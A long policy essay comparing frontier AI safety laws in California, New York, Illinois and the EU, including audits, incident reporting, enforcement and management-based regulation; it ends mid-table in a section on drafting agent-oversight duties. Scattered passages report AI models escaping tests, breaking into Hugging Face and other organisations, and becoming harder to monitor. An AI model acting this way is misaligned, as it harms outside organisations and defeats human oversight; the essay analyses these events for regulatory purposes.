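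### New York drops audits and Illinois adds them

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier version would have required developers to write a safety protocol and also to take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. Those words are vague, but a judge would have decided what they meant, so a developer could not have protected itself just by promising little. CSIS reports that an earlier version would also have barred developers from deploying high-risk models.

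Versions of the bill also required independent checks, which met fierce opposition. CCIA, an association of technology companies, argued that mandatory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". It pointed out that even the EU's code of practice let developers assess their own models in some cases. The final act left out the requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2025, California legislators had similarly amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed that duty before the final vote.

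Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 with its audit requirement intact. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three states' laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California requires transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds independent audits. The Illinois requirements for frameworks and audits take effect in January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

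| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independent check | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used one | Optional, with similar disclosure | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
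| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

(CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the bill both give 72 hours.)

The shorter deadlines in Illinois would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in either, because the Illinois bill defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does. The bill's penalties are somewhat higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

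### What an auditor can conclude

The law firm Cooley sees the audits as a change from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)). This is accurate but incomplete, because the developer decides what its processes are intended to do.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within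 30 days of receiving it.

Such an audit could probably settle the dispute over OpenAI's tiers. The auditor could ask for the records on Astra, which neither the Midas Project nor a reader of the system card can get, and see whether anyone had assigned a loss-of-control tier or decided that this was not practicable.

However, the bill does not ask the auditor whether the developer's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough. How much an audit establishes therefore depends on how the developer has phrased its commitments. The ones in this table are invented, though a few resemble OpenAI's wording:

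| Commitment in the framework | What the auditor can check | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm tests every model for weapons knowledge before release | The contract, the test report and the release date | Whether the developer kept its promise |
| We do not release a model that scores above 60 per cent on our hacking test | The test logs | Whether it kept its promise, but not whether 60 per cent is too high |
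| We assign a risk tier where appropriate and practicable | Records of why a model has no tier | Whether somebody considered the question |
| We release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Minutes of the decision | That managers called the risk acceptable, not that it was |

A developer that wrote only commitments like the last two could pass every audit. Its auditor would be like a bank inspector who finds a policy on human review and a clerk's signature on each file.

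The Illinois audit checks whether the company did what it was required to do, whereas a model evaluation tests what the model can do, such as whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. The bill requires the framework to describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but it does not require the developer to hire any.

Illinois's law may also let developers look for a lenient auditor, as employers could for New York City's audits of hiring software. Illinois has better safeguards than the city. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and few firms are likely to have that expertise, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.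 The attorney general could reduce this risk by comparing audit reports with later incidents.

### Expertise and incentives

The main argument for letting developers write the rules is that legislators do not know enough to write them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three state laws. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. OpenAI's framework gives this argument some support. OpenAI trains these models and still calls its own loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so a state legislature would probably not have produced better ones in 2025, and it would have struggled to revise them each time the models changed.

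Disclosure may also help legislators write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as a way to gather the information that future policy will need. Once several developers publish their thresholds, officials can compare them and ask why one company stops at a level of danger that another accepts. Most large developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the states required little new, but they added penalties for companies that break their published commitments. Schuett and colleagues similarly proposed starting with principles, but only if regulators and third parties closely monitored compliance.

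SB 53 does little to meet that condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The accusation against OpenAI reached the public this way, through a small non-profit and a magazine. Incident reports could also provide little evidence. If an escape and a break-in do not count as a critical safety incident, the state's first annual report in January 2027 may contain very little, even after an eventful year. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

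More monitoring would not remove the incentive to write vague commitments. Suppose Company A promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, and Company B promises to consult outsiders "as appropriate". Both then release equally dangerous models after two weeks of outside testing. Company A has broken the law and could owe $1 million, while Company B has complied. Company A's lawyers will probably recommend Company B's wording for next year's framework. Stricter enforcement, including the Illinois audits, makes that wording more attractive.

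OpenAI's two documents show how a company can respond to this incentive without giving up its more ambitious practices. OpenAI designed the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and it uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. Only the first is its framework under SB 53, so OpenAI could probably fall short of the Preparedness Framework without breaking the duty to comply, as long as it made no misleading statement about that document. This means its strictest commitments need not be legally binding. OpenAI may have good reasons for the split, such as wanting to revise an internal method without a formal notice each time.

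Several things limit how far a developer can weaken its framework. The framework must cover all ten topics, and the developer has to justify any material change in public, where journalists, customers and its own staff can object. Large developers that also operate in Europe have to satisfy the EU's rules. But none of these pressures sets a minimum, and the frameworks are already weak. CSIS cites an assessment by SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, in which the best framework scored 34 per cent.

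The laws also leave the most important decision, whether to release a model, to the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of vetted organisations because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this, and that another company might have released the model. SB 53 would require a developer to withhold such a model only if the developer had promised to do so in its framework. Otherwise, it could legally release the model after publishing a summary of the risks.

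CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. The realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may therefore have been no law at all. That was a good reason to pass it, but it is a weaker reason to leave it unchanged now that its gaps are visible. SB 53 would allow OpenAI to respond to the Midas Project either by adding tiers to its next system card or by deleting the tiers from its framework and publishing a justification within 30 days.

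## The EU's duties for the most capable models

Under the EU's AI Act, as in California, the developers of the most capable models largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But the EU also has a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, that can demand their reasons, test their models and have them taken off the market. The office has had these powers since 2 August 2026, but by early December it was publicly known to have used only the power to demand information.

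### Article 55 and the models it covers

Article 55 sets four duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and adequately secure the models and the hardware they run on. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. A risk is systemic if it comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the duties as a second tier, on top of baseline requirements for every provider of a general-purpose model.

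The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. It specifies who must comply, who enforces the rules and what the penalty is, but words such as "adequate" leave open what compliance requires and how to test for it.

A code of practice, drafted by independent experts over nine months and published by the Commission in July 2025, provides the detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk and includes a statement by the experts who chaired its drafting. The chairs had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

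### From Article 55 to a report for the AI Office

The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures. It is most precise on incidents, where it replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights

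The time limit starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, so an inspector can check compliance mostly by comparing dates. A cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore fits the code much better than it fits California's definition of a critical safety incident.

The duty to assess and reduce risk is much harder to pin down. The table follows it from Article 55 to the Model Report, the document that the AI Office receives:

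| Step | What the text requires | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | How to do it |
| Measure 4.1 | Set measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin and justify both | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is and which tier is acceptable |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Whether they are |
| Measure 7.2 | Explain in the Model Report why the risks are acceptable and what would change that | How much explanation is enough |
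| Measure 7.7 | Give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market | Very little, though the office may accept a short interim report first |

The safety margin alone can determine whether a provider releases a model. Suppose a provider considers a model too dangerous once it completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 52 per cent. The model passes with a margin of 5 points, which sets the limit at 55 per cent, but a margin of 10 points lowers the limit to 50 per cent, so the provider must add safeguards or hold the model back. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and account for uncertainties, such as tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do.

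The code does limit the provider's freedom in places. Every signatory must assess the risks of loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each of these four, the provider must define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The framework that OpenAI uses to comply with California's law covers much the same four risks but sets no tiers for manipulation. If OpenAI relies on the same framework in Europe, the company appears to fall short of the code.

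The AI Office also receives far more evidence than a reader of a Californian framework. The Model Report must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. An official who thinks a threshold is too high can therefore cite this evidence. The public gets less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so an outside group like the Midas Project might have nothing to compare.

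Even a full report can present a judgement as a technical fact. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done it. This is cautious, but it still reflects a judgement about which error to prefer. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests would not settle whether releasing it was acceptable. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office list the points at which providers make such judgements and require providers to explain each judgement, without prescribing the answer.

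### Who answers for the risk

Commitment 8 concerns the people who manage systemic risk inside the company, whom Article 55 does not mention. Signatories must define who is responsible (Measure 8.1), give those people appropriate resources (8.2) and promote a "healthy risk culture" (8.3). Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities and describes arrangements that a signatory can adopt to be presumed to satisfy it:

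| Responsibility | Arrangement in the code | What an organisation chart cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body oversees risk management | Whether it ever questions a release |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products manage the risks they create | Whether they would accept a costly delay |
| Support and monitoring | Another executive, who does not run research or products, monitors the process | Whether this person sees test results in time to object |
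| Assurance | An internal auditor or similar person reports to the board | Whether the audit looks beyond the paperwork |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the three measures by analysing their wording and purpose and comparing them with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for each measure and adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it treats as most in need of clarification.

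A checklist suits Measure 8.1 fairly well because an inspector can tell from a few documents whether the chief risk officer also runs research. A company that combines the two jobs would have to explain why. Separating them matters because someone whose main task is to release models quickly has a reason to play down their risks.

A company can set up every role and still give the people in them no influence. Suppose one chief risk officer has two staff and receives the test results the evening before a release, while another has 40 staff, guaranteed computing time and three weeks to study the results. Both companies would have the same organisation chart. Measures 8.2 and 8.3 cover this difference, but the report gives only priorities for them, not a checklist.

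The AI Office could tell the two companies apart by asking when each officer received the results, what resources they requested and got, and what happened when they objected. The number of objections, like an override rate, would prove little by itself. Signatories already have to keep track of key decisions and provide that information on request. The checklist makes the division of roles operational, but it will encourage box-ticking if the AI Office accepts a completed list as proof that the roles work.

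### A voluntary code without legal protection

Article 55 is binding, but the code is voluntary. The Commission presents the code as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, the technical standards that shift the burden of proof to the authorities. The European Parliament's research service points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Martino Lena therefore seems to be wrong that signing the code creates a "presumption of compliance". The code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could find that a company had followed every measure and still breached Article 55.

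OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Providers that have not signed the code have the same duties under Article 55. They can show compliance through "other appropriate methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but must persuade the AI Office that those methods are adequate. A non-signatory might submit its own risk assessment with different tiers and deadlines and explain why it protects the public as well as the code would. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, expect signatories to face potentially fewer audits and easier information requests. The advantage of signing is thus mainly practical. This gives the office some influence over companies that want to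 avoid disputes with it, but not over a company willing to argue about what Article 55 means.

### What the AI Office can do and what it has done

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission enforce them for the first year. The maximum fine is now 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

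| Power | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | Requests to many providers in August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92) | None |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | None, though a spokesperson has mentioned recalls publicly |
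| Fine a provider (Article 101) | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of models with systemic risk, reports that these providers received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects providers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

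The Commission's language became sharper as more incidents came to light. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Regnier added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, though at that point the only enforcement step it had announced was to ask questions.

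In early October the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had gone on to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

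The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations that month.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and asking for information before imposing penalties is sensible. But an answer from OpenAI is only the company's own account of events. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several non-profits ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their evaluation results and use of computing power.

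That will take staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The *New York Times* put the AI safety unit, probably the same team, at about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The chairs of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100. If 15 providers were covered, the unit would have fewer than three people for each. Each provider may have several models and must normally update the reports on its most capable ones every six months.

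### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

The AI Office may also lack authority over the incidents that prompted its questions. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties begin when a model's large pre-training run starts and end when the model is retired. The code supports this reading because its signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". On that view, a model that nobody outside the company can use is not yet a product. A voluntary code cannot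 extend the Act to activities the Act exempts, so the Commission would need to base its case on the Act itself.

The Commission's strongest powers are also poorly suited to such incidents. It cannot recall a model that was never on the market, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that a provider can simply report that it has shut the model down. Pandit suggests checking whether companies kept their commitments under the code and clarifying which precautions regulators could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem. Such precautions would be more useful than a recall because they could prevent the next escape.

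Incident reporting has been uneven too. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

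OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged this and that the Act required a report. A missing report should be easier to prove than an unacceptable risk, because nobody has to decide where a threshold should lie. But OpenAI could argue that the duty did not cover a model in testing. The incident also happened before the AI Office had the power to impose fines.

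## Why some duties became checkable and others did not

OpenAI could dispute whether the EU's reporting duty applied to a model in testing, much as New York employers dispute whether the audit law covers their software. Both disputes are about when a duty applies, which is one of the six elements of an operational requirement. Comparing all eight cases shows which of these elements lawmakers tend to leave open.

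| Duty | Who is bound | When | Required act | Test | Evidence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explanation and human review | Whoever controls the data, including some credit agencies | If a decision is "solely" automated; unclear until courts ruled | Explain the decision, allow human intervention | Courts supplied much of it by 2025 | Company records, which authorities and courts can demand | Authorities and courts; fines up to 4% of turnover |
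| US credit: reasons for refusal | Lenders | Within 30 days of a complete application | Give the principal reasons, or offer to | The lender must really have considered them | Letters and scoring records | Federal and state agencies; the main federal one has cut back |
| Canada: human decision-maker | About 97 federal institutions | Systems at the top two risk levels | A human makes the final decision | None for the quality of the review | Published assessments, but no list of systems that need one | Treasury Board, inside government |
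| New York City: bias audit | Employers and employment agencies | If software carries enough weight, which employers judge | Publish a yearly audit | A formula but no pass mark | Posted audits | City department; up to $1,500 a day |
| EU: oversight of high-risk AI | Providers and deployers | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Enable and assign effective oversight | Awaiting a technical standard | Manuals, training records and logs | National authorities; fines up to 3% of turnover |
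| China: chatbot safety | Providers of public services | Before launch | Test the model and file the results | Numerical pass marks, plus unpublished local demands | Company report and officials' own questions | Regulator can refuse the filing |
| California: frontier frameworks | Large frontier developers | At each release and continuously | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer writes it | Public summaries; internal records stay private | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
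| EU: systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Since August 2025; disputed for internal tests | Assess and reduce risks | The provider sets risk tiers and justifies them | Reports to the AI Office | AI Office; fines up to 3% of turnover |

Colorado's repealed law resembles the EU's high-risk rules in that no company ever had to comply with it. South Korea's government, like China's, wrote much of the detail for its law, but it set no test for a good explanation or a competent supervisor.

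These laws usually make clear whom they bind and what a violation can cost. They are much less clear about what counts as compliance and what evidence would show it. Officials can most easily check the duties covering American credit letters and Chinese chatbots. In both cases, someone other than the company set the standard, and officials can check the company's account against other evidence, such as a lender's scoring records or a chatbot's answers to new questions. Large fines do not make up for a missing standard. The GDPR allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover throughout the years when it was unclear what an explanation had to contain.

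### Six ways to fail

The duties that outsiders could not check failed in different ways:

- **The company decides whether the law covers it.** New York employers judge for themselves how much weight their hiring software carries.
- **The duty names a document and not a result.** South Korean companies must have and follow a plan for explaining decisions, but nobody has to test whether the explanations make sense to the people who receive them.
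- **No pass mark exists.** A Canadian official who accepts a recommendation within seconds still counts as having made the decision.
- **The detail arrives late.** The EU's standard on human oversight was still unfinished in October 2026, two months after the original start date for the duty.
- **Outsiders cannot see the evidence.** Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether it considered a loss-of-control tier for GPT-6 Astra.
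- **The enforcer lacks staff or waits for complaints.** The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began.

Only the problem of late detail may go away with time. The others can last as long as the law does, and fixing one alone often achieves little. For example, a pass mark affects only companies that accept that the law covers them, and published evidence helps only if someone has time to read it.

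### Symbols that courts accept

The sociologist Lauren Edelman proposed an explanation for why empty compliance can last. Laws against discrimination do not specify what makes an employer fair, so employers adopt visible structures, such as complaint procedures and anti-harassment policies. Their lawyers present these in court as signs of fairness, and judges gradually accept them as such. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations the law is supposed to govern end up shaping its meaning.

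*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had such structures. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff lacked clout, or when the legal argument required a ruling on something about the organisation that nobody could observe.

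*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) extends the theory to privacy law. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with one executive's statement that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". The sample is small, and a log kept for self-protection may still be accurate. Waldman also argues that American regulators have accepted statements from company officers in place of independent investigation, but concedes that it was too early to assess how far this process had gone in privacy law. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, writes on TeachPrivacy that the critique makes important points but many privacy laws and company programmes are generally good.

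Edelman's account of companies fits many of the eight cases. A clerk who confirms every refusal and a framework full of "where appropriate" are both symbolic structures. Her account of courts fits less well. Uber's reviews satisfied the lower court in Amsterdam, but the appeal court there and the CJEU in SCHUFA did not treat a formal human role as enough.

These rulings may be exceptions, though. The Uber drivers had the support of an organisation, and most rejected applicants don't. The SCHUFA ruling also depended on how closely lenders follow scores, which courts can observe. Whether a recruiter's oversight is "effective" depends largely on what she notices and thinks, so if Edelman was right, judges will be tempted to accept a manual and a training certificate as evidence that it is.

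The AI Act also builds in some deference from the start, through a presumption of conformity for companies that follow a harmonised standard. This gives companies certainty, which is sensible if the standard requires steps that protect people. But if the standard requires only procedures, companies will have legal backing for box-ticking before a court has heard any case.

### Audits that check paperwork

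Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in the 1990s that as audits spread, they come to examine an organisation's systems of control more than the work itself. An auditor who cannot judge whether a hospital treats patients well can still confirm that it has a complaints procedure. Power's idea became so popular that even Maltby's critique of it, *There is no such thing as audit society*, begins by acknowledging its extraordinary success.

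Power's argument fits the Illinois audits, at least on paper, because they cover a developer's procedures but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It fits New York City's audits poorly, because they measure what the software does to applicants, and their main faults are in coverage and data. It also doesn't fit China's checks, in which officials question the chatbot themselves. Audits seem most likely to become paperwork when the result is hard to measure, and a low risk of catastrophe is harder to measure than a selection rate.

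### Vague wording as the price of a law

Legislators may also knowingly accept vague wording because a precise law would not pass. Companies that would fight a yearly audit may tolerate a duty to take "appropriate" measures, since they can decide later what that means.

The frontier AI laws fit this explanation best, since California and New York both dropped mandatory outside checks before their bills became law. But Illinois kept its audits, so the concessions needed to pass a law vary by state. Colorado's duty of reasonable care did not survive, even though its wording was vague.

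The EU routinely leaves the technical detail of product laws to standards bodies, so bargaining does not explain its Article 14 particularly well. China's regulators had no opposition party to win over, yet they also began with a broad rule requiring "effective measures", perhaps because it was quicker to write.

After New York City passed its law, industry lobbying helped to shape a more precise definition that excluded many employers from it. People who want checkable duties therefore need to follow the rule-making as well as the vote.

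The three explanations are compatible because they concern different people. Legislators leave a duty vague, companies build something that looks like compliance, and inspectors check what they can. None of these explanations accounts for why American credit letters did better. The most likely reason is that Congress left the details to an agency that wrote them down, so the wording of the statute mattered less.

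### When companies have to write their own plans

Research on other industries gives some reason to think that companies can write useful safety plans of their own, although Edelman and Power's work suggests that they would mostly produce paperwork. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three ways to regulate a company. A regulator can prescribe its equipment or methods, limit the harm it causes, or require it to analyse its own risks and plan how to reduce them. They call the last approach management-based regulation, and think it works best when companies differ greatly and regulators cannot easily measure the harm.

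California's frontier law and the EU's duties for the most capable models largely follow this approach. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends it for AI in general because AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed rules to cover them all.

Some of the best evidence comes from food safety. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a company examines each stage of production for hazards and identifies the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, then checks that the limit is met and records what it does when something goes wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration made this compulsory for juice in *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001). In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used illness data from 1998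 to 2008 to compare changes with and without the rule, and estimated that it prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

Planning duties also seem to have reduced pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied just over 31,000 plants and found that those under such laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Using 16 years of data, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimates that state pollution prevention programmes, many of them voluntary, reduced pollution by 11 to 15 per cent.

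It is less certain that the gains lasted. An average over several years can hide a fading effect, and the juice data end within eight years of the rule. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies must keep updating their plans to prevent "risk management decay", and that good results are "never guaranteed".

Planning may not account for all of the improvement either, because the juice rule also set a numerical standard. Processors had to reduce the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, according to an industry representative quoted by Just Food. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that regulators tend to combine planning duties with more specific rules. The pollution figures have a different weakness, because factories report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that closer monitoring could raise or lower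 the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Food plant inspectors ran into similar trouble to AI regulators. Coglianese and Lazer report that the FDA could visit fish processors only once a year and examined one product line each time. In about half of these visits, the line was not running, so the inspector could check only paperwork. Three years after the duty began, most processors' plans still broke the rules. Meat plants always had government inspectors on site, but those inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. The two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan.

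Companies also had little reason to list a hazard that an inspector was unlikely to find, especially if it was expensive to fix. Frontier developers have a similar incentive to leave demanding commitments out of their frameworks.

Self-written plans can therefore reduce harm even when enforcement is patchy, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Edelman and Power. But it supports the frontier laws only weakly, because researchers could count illnesses and pounds of chemicals, whereas a framework meant to prevent a rare catastrophe could be useless for years without anyone noticing.

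### Whether precise rules invite box-ticking too

Precise rules do not prevent box-ticking. American lenders could tick the closest of 23 reasons on a sample form, and a Chinese provider can train its chatbot on the questions it will use in its own test.

Precise rules make box-ticking easier to catch. Massachusetts could compare the reasons on Earnest's menu with the factors in its models, and Chinese officials can ask the chatbot new questions. A Canadian inspector who suspects an official of approving everything without reading it has no comparable requirement to cite. Vague duties can also fail in court. Waldman notes that in 2018 an American appeals court refused to enforce an order requiring the company LabMD to make its data security "reasonable", because the order was too vague.

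Precise rules can also measure the wrong thing, which is a more serious problem. China's test gives privacy so little weight that a provider can pass honestly without protecting it. An official applying the original phrase "effective measures" could at least have objected. Somebody therefore has to check whether the test measures the harm it is supposed to prevent, and change it if it doesn't. China had a chance to do this when it turned its 2024 document into a national standard, but it left the pass mark for answers unchanged.

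## Drafting requirements for frontier AI developers

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises to make this principle central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The sentence would fail as a legal duty for much the same reasons as "AI systems shall be subject to human oversight". No legislature has adopted it yet, so there is still time to draft it well.

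Burnham, the prime minister, added four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. In a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggests that the experts could be "potentially embedded" in AI companies. The guardrails indicate what developers might have to do and what evidence they might have to provide, but they contain no test and no penalty. Burnham called them the start of a conversation. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

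### Three versions of one duty

Suppose a legislature applies the principle to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. It could begin by requiring a specific act: "A frontier developer must have a trained person approve each high-risk action by an AI agent before the agent carries it out." An inspector could check whether the approval step exists. But the developer would decide which actions are high-risk, and its reviewers could approve every action they see.

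A full clause would supply all six elements. The figures here are only examples:

| Element | Full clause |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any large frontier developer |
| When it applies | Before an agent that the developer runs itself, including in a test, enters a restricted part of another organisation's computers, copies model weights or changes its own monitoring |
| Required act | A trained reviewer examines the proposed action and the agent's log, then approves or blocks the action |
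| Test | In a yearly trial with at least 600 planted errors, reviewers catch 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and wrongly block no more than 5 per cent of sound actions |
| Evidence | A log of every review, and the results of every trial, which an outside evaluator sends straight to the regulator |
| Enforcement and consequence | The regulator can inspect without notice. A developer that fails must keep its agents from taking these actions until it passes, and a breach can cost it up to 3 per cent of turnover |

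The three versions treat the same conduct very differently:

| What the developer does | Principle | Required act | Full clause |
|---|---|---|---|
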